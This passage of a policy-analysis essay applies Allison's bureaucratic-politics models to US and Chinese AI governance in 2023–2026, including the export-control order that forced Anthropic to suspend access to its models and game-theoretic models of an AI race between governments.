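To settle the matter, investigators would have to show who last updated the record, whether any procedure required a second check, and whether Maven or a person proposed the target. The Pentagon began its inquiry in March. CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon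 had still not released them by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026).

### The fight over who tests AI systems

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI system so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Officials began to argue over who should test such systems before release. Commerce wanted its own civilian testing centre to do the testing, national security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to do it, and a third group wanted as little regulation as possible, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. On 5 May the Commerce centre announced testing agreements with three companies. Days later its staff had to take the announcement down without being told why.

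Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent, the treasury secretary, thought the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. On 21 May Trump postponed an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the adviser David Sacks had just spoken with him, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

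He signed a revised version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. Companies would give the government up to 30 days of early access instead of 90, and the revised text named the secretary of commerce among the officials to consult. Model III explains this episode well because the players wanted different things and the changes show roughly who gained.

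The final text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA's director decides which AI systems are powerful enough to fall under the order. Review is voluntary, and the order does not authorize compulsory licensing. The agencies had 60 days to design the review process, so it did not yet exist when they might have used it.

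### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe what happened next. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the systems, and Commerce gave it 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both systems down for everyone.

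Officials and Anthropic disagree about whose fault this was. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. A second source said the company at first refused to do anything. Anthropic denies refusing and says the government had explicitly approved the release. It added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other companies' systems could find them too. Both sides had reasons to shift the blame. They could also both be partly right about the approval, since one office may have been satisfied with the safeguards while another was not. Saying that "the government" approved the release treats it as a single actor, as Allison's Model I does, and leaves out which office gave the approval.

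The jailbreak may have been more an opportunity to impose the controls than the reason for them. The administration had threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with suspected Chinese ties had access to Mythos. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

Commerce issued the order as an export control, using a type of letter it sends regularly. These "is-informed" letters tell companies privately that a particular export needs a licence, and Commerce has used them for chip sales to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. This letter's reach was new, however. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that three opinions Commerce had published since 2009 did not count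 remote use of software as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

This is strong evidence for Model II. The executive order gave Commerce only a consulting role, but Commerce had a tool that took effect the same afternoon. In the Megaspeed dispute, Commerce had used its control of drafting to delay, and in June that control let it act within hours.

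*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls the letter a stark contradiction of the executive order. That is too strong as a legal claim, because the order left agencies' existing powers intact. But the two were hard to reconcile as policy, because ten days after Trump promised voluntary review, a company needed permission to keep selling its product.

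The letter also worked against other government goals. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though they may have kept earlier versions. The letter also conflicted with the administration's programme to promote American AI exports, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes.

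Officials eased the restrictions fairly quickly. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on both systems on 30 June after a review. Access began to return the next day.

### Who controls AI safety policy now

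The June letter changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary review framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check which agency makes the final decision.

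On 29 September, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports the first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

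Authority is now split. The NSA's director decides which systems count as most powerful, Commerce can issue compulsory licensing letters, and a White House task force sets deadlines under the accord. The task force cannot use voluntary promises to stop a release, so Commerce probably still matters most in an emergency.

### Anticipating the next emergency

Suppose that in 2027 a bank discovers criminals using a popular AI system to break into payment networks, and the government has a day to respond. Each model suggests a question to ask and a prediction that could turn out wrong.

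| Model | Question | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | What response serves the country? | Officials restrict all systems with the same dangerous ability and keep access for government defenders. | They restrict one company and knowingly leave equally dangerous rivals alone, or cut off their own defenders. |
| II | What procedures already exist? | The first compulsory measure is another Commerce licensing letter. | The first compulsory measure uses a different power, such as the president's emergency economic powers. |
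| III | Who is in the room, and who controls the next step? | If departments disagree and the president does not settle it, the department issuing the order decides its timing and scope. | The issuing department gives way to the others without the president stepping in. |

Model I explains the events of 12 June poorly, because officials restricted only one company and cut off some of their own analysts. However, the comparison with rival systems comes from Anthropic, and officials may have believed that Fable was more dangerous. Over three weeks, officials restored access for important defenders and asked OpenAI for similar caution. The model explains this longer period better, so a government may need time to behave like a rational actor.

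Model II's prediction matches what happened in June, but this is weak evidence for the model because the prediction was written with June in mind. Officials have since had time to prepare something else, so whether they use the letter again will be a better test.

The events of June hardly test Model III, because there is no good evidence that any department opposed the letter, although the players had fought over the executive order in May. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports a clash over who should lead, in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

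This partly supports Imbrie's claim that bureaucratic politics fades in a crisis. Officials argued for weeks about a voluntary review, then imposed a compulsory order in about a day. But Imbrie expected agencies to defer to the president, and Herrera and Nolan describe no decision by Trump that Friday. Officials instead relied on an existing procedure, much as Kennedy had to work with the air strike plan the Air Force already had.

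If that happens again, any improvement to the response should come before the emergency. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical thresholds at which an AI system becomes a concern, using a category it already has for new technologies. Officials could then use a narrower measure than a ban on every foreign user.

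## Do the models apply to China, and what do they change in the picture of an AI race?

Outsiders learn about the disputes in Washington from leaks, congressional inquiries and lawsuits. Chinese officials leak far less, and they answer to no independent legislature or court. Scholars of China nevertheless developed a theory close to Model III in the 1980s, when economic reform gave foreign researchers access to many government offices.

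### Fragmented authoritarianism

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out this theory, known as fragmented authoritarianism, in a 1988 book on Chinese policymaking. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) then tested it on more parts of the state. According to the theory, authority below the top leaders is split among bodies that cannot give one another orders. A ministry and a province have the same rank, for example, so a project that needs both goes ahead only if they agree. The reforms of the 1980s widened these splits. Localities gained their own money outside the central budget. Leaders also became less likely to purge officials for backing a losing proposal, so officials argued harder for what they wanted.

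Lieberthal compared the theory with Allison's *Essence of Decision*. Both explain policy by the interests and routines of agencies, and neither denies that leaders try to solve problems rationally. But Allison placed bargaining at the top, among the president's advisers, while in China it is strongest between the ministries and the provinces. Above the ministries, a handful of party leaders deal with one another personally, and no law or rule stops them from taking away a ministry's powers. An American agency can turn to Congress for protection, while a Chinese ministry depends on the party that appoints its minister. Local governments also matter much more in the theory about China than in Allison's.

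Nina Halpern's chapter in the 1992 volume describes how research institutes and ministries competed in the 1980s to convince Premier Zhao Ziyang. She called this "competitive persuasion" and distinguished it from bargaining, because the institutes had nothing to trade. The same distinction applies to Kennedy's advisers in 1962.

*Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) showed that outsiders such as journalists, campaigners and officials from minor agencies had begun to influence some policies in China by reframing issues. Supporters of a dam near an ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan had presented the project as economic development. Opponents presented it as a threat to China's heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau grounds to take part. In Allison's terms, the opponents had opened the action channel to a new player.

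The theory rests on uneven evidence. Researchers in the 1980s interviewed mostly economic officials, rarely reached anyone above vice-minister, and learned little about the party. They found less bargaining in the other areas they managed to study, such as education, personnel and the military. Lieberthal concluded that officials bargain when money or other tangible resources are at stake, when each side needs the other, and when the rules are unclear. Only some AI policy fits this description. Agencies typically bargain over things like subsidies, chips and data centres, but censorship of chatbots belongs to propaganda work, where the party sets the limits. The theory therefore implies that bargaining over AI should increase as officials come to see it as an industry.

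### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's rules for chatbots and image generators are a good test of the models because both the draft and the final version are public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, published the draft on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate". *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) called this requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final rules, published in July, were much softer, although experts had expected the draft to become law largely unchanged. The table draws on comparisons from The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, the Future of Privacy Forum, and Teng (2023), a reporter for the news agency AFP.

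| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No clear exemption for research or in-house tools | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Banned output | Providers must retrain the system within three months | No deadline, and other fixes are allowed |
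| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,800) | Warnings or suspension, with heavier penalties only for breaking other laws |

The changes made the controls less burdensome, but companies still had to register their services, pass a security review and block content that went against "core socialist values".

The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final rules: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is China's economic planning agency; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the broadcasting regulator. The number of signatures proves little. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that the CAC had also drafted two earlier sets of rules alone, on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, and that other agencies signed both final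 versions. However, the NDRC and the science ministry, which both have reason to promote AI, had signed neither of the earlier sets. In 2023 the NDRC signed second, directly after the CAC, and the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence in the Chinese system.

*China’s censors back down on generative AI*, from the German China think tank MERICS, credits public comments and industry concerns for the CAC's retreat. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe this pressure in more detail. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, and the technology company Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly. But Singer and Sheehan also stress that leaders had new priorities. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, American chip controls looked like a serious threat, and the economy had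 grown by only 3.1 percent in 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum emphasizes the CAC's reduced role, and The China Project saw the science ministry as a possible counterweight to the CAC.

In *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, Brussee (2026) tried to separate these influences by using software to compare drafts with final versions across the CAC's documents. He concluded that a consultation's effect depends more on the complexity of the bureaucracy and the preferences of officials than on pressure from society. On this view, the comments from Baidu and the scholars mattered because some officials already wanted to promote the industry. The consultation showed officials where security and development conflicted, and they adjusted the balance.

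The timing also counts against a pure Model I explanation. ChatGPT, the chip controls and the slowdown all came before April, so a unitary actor that had decided to put growth first would have had little reason to publish such a strict draft. Model II explains the draft better, because the CAC regulated chatbots much as it had regulated news feeds and deepfakes. Model III plausibly explains the retreat, but there is less evidence for it, and no published record shows the NDRC or the science ministry demanding a particular change. Top leaders may have told the CAC to relax the rules and the NDRC to sign, in which case the NDRC's signature did not cause the retreat.

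### Has Xi Jinping ended the bargaining?

The agencies have since divided the work. The CAC still controls content, and it registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. In March 2025 it joined the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator, but not the NDRC, in issuing rules on labelling AI-generated material. The NDRC handles the economic side, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, put it in charge of coordinating "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy. The science ministry led AI policy from 2017 to 2020 but has since lost influence to both. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time. In January 2026 Brussee still described the CAC as dominant in internet regulation.

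This division of labour might be orderly delegation rather than bargaining. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era* makes the strong case that Xi has fundamentally transformed the old system of competing agencies and localities. Bartley (2025) argues more cautiously in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that the party now treats AI, advanced chips and computing as matters of national security and directs government, industry and research in these fields from the centre. Local governments had led much of China's AI development after 2017, but they chased economic returns and neglected the centre's security goals. China had aimed to make 70 percent of its chips itself by 2025, but by 2024 estimates put the share at 30 percent. From 2022 the central government took more control over coordination.

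Bartley thinks a hybrid describes China best, with central control in strategic technologies and local competition where growth and markets matter more. He rejects the view of China as a unitary, rational actor because it misses the friction between people pursuing their own interests. His evidence suggests that central control is incomplete even in AI. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticized local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries, which he would hardly have needed to do if they had been following a central plan. Singer and Sheehan found that local governments and state companies rushed to adopt AI systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek that year despite heavy debts, partly to show superiors that they were competent. Liaoning province set a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

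An earlier case suggests why tighter control at the top may not end bargaining lower down. In 2017 Xi took personal charge of a new commission to bring military and civilian industry together. In *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, Lim (2021) found that the commission gave the policy much more authority than it had under Xi's predecessor. But the military, the planning agency and the agency that supervises state companies still seemed to have different goals, and Lim could not tell whether the old divisions had gone.

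In Sheehan's account of Chinese AI regulation, Xi sets the direction and can settle any dispute, but he does not seem to write the rules. Mid-level officials work those out with scholars and companies. Krasner's objection that Allison underrated the US president's power applies even more strongly to Xi, who can overrule or reorganize any agency. The models are therefore most useful for the many decisions that never reach him.

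### Races between single choosers

Theories of an AI race usually leave all of this out. A well-known example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins.

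A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. If two teams both know that one leads by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The trailing team has no reason to overtake if losing is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.5, that level rises to 0.4.

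The teams could be companies or countries, but each is a unitary actor that chooses one safety level and implements it exactly. Both assumptions could be wrong for a government. The safety level might result from a dispute like the one between the CAC and the agencies that promoted growth, and officials might not enforce what their leaders chose.

A simpler game illustrates how imperfect execution can matter. Two governments each decide whether to race or hold back. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each is sure that the other will hold back, neither gains by racing, because it would get 3 instead of 4.

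Now suppose that the rival's leaders sincerely order restraint, but their agencies carry it out only with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 4*q* on average, while racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back pays only when

4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/3.

If the agencies are 90 percent reliable, holding back is worth 3.6 and racing 2.9. At 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5. So two governments could race even though both leaders want restraint and believe each other's promises, because they doubt each other's agencies.

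This result assumes that leaders would rather keep an agreement than cheat on it. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, each side would do better to race whatever the value of *q*, and better-disciplined agencies would not help.

### When division speeds up a race and when it slows one

The game also suggests, as a rough rule, that internal division speeds up a race when any one agency or city can break the restraint by itself. Suppose restraint requires four agencies to comply, and each does so 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, just below the threshold.

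If racing needs everyone's consent, division within a government has the opposite effect. Suppose a crash programme needs approval from four bodies, and each independently approves 70 percent of the time. All four approve only about 24 percent of the time, so there is a 76 percent chance that the government holds back. A rival that knows these odds is then better off holding back, even without an agreement.

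*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that domestic laws, institutions and business interests restrain the United States, China and the European Union in the contest over chips more than accounts based on threats and power suggest. American chip companies lobby to keep their Chinese customers. A president can respond quickly to a Chinese breakthrough by executive action, but a response that needs several agencies or Congress takes longer. Chinese leaders depend on economic growth for legitimacy, so they tend to choose retaliation that does little harm at home. The article presents its argument as an addition to the usual accounts and expects the contest to continue.

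Their Chinese evidence includes both effects. After the central government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and encouraged local governments to join, cities rushed into poorly prepared projects. Ventures in Wuhan, Chengdu and Nanjing stalled or went bankrupt. Bradford and colleagues count this as a constraint on Chinese strategy, since the money was largely wasted. But no city needed the others' consent, so together they invested more than the central government had intended. A foreign government that saw only the total might take it as a sign of the central government's resolve and spend more in response.

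Chinese officials can also enforce restraint effectively. In 2023 they began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and shipments to the United States fell to zero. Here *q* was close to 1, because exports pass through customs and a single licensing system. An agreement to limit AI would be easier to trust if it worked through a similar chokepoint, such as permits for the largest data centres, than if it relied on every province and company to hold back. Chinese leaders would have to make the same estimate about Washington, where the listing of Megaspeed stalled for months.

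Domestic interests can ease the contest between governments without slowing AI development. When Nvidia persuades an American president to allow more chip sales to China, the sales ease the trade conflict and also give Chinese companies more computing power. Bradford and colleagues have good grounds to expect domestic interests to limit escalation over trade, but their argument gives less reason to expect slower or more careful AI development.

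### The case for treating states as single actors

A race model that included every agency would have so many variables that it could explain any outcome, which was Bendor and Hammond's complaint about Model III. A single number such as *q* captures much of what internal politics adds to the game. Unitary models also do well over longer periods. Singer and Sheehan explain the main swings in Chinese AI policy since 2017 by two factors, the leaders' confidence in China's technology and the state of the economy. Leaders tightened control when both were strong and loosened it when both were weak. This explanation is close to Model I and accounts for the direction of policy without mentioning the CAC or the NDRC. It is less useful after early 2025, when DeepSeek restored the leaders' confidence while the economy stayed weak, and it does little to predict how strict a particular rule will be.

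Allison's own writing on AI mostly treats countries as single actors. His 2019 article "Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?" compares two countries as rivals with different strengths, and Bartley cites it in describing the debate over whether China acts as a single, coordinated player. His book *Destined for War* (2017) is about rising and ruling powers in general, and Bradford and colleagues treat it as one of the gloomiest accounts based on external rivalry. In a 2023 article on AI arms control, Allison and Henry Kissinger urged the American and Chinese presidents to discuss the dangers directly. But they also noted that private companies, not governments, were leading AI development, so they did not treat the state as the only actor.

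This is not necessarily inconsistent, because Allison never wanted to discard Model I. In *Essence of Decision* he used it to describe the broad context in which agencies and officials act. A warning about rivalry between two countries can reasonably stay at that level, but a proposal for arms control must also consider the agencies, provinces and companies that may fail to keep a limit two presidents have agreed on.
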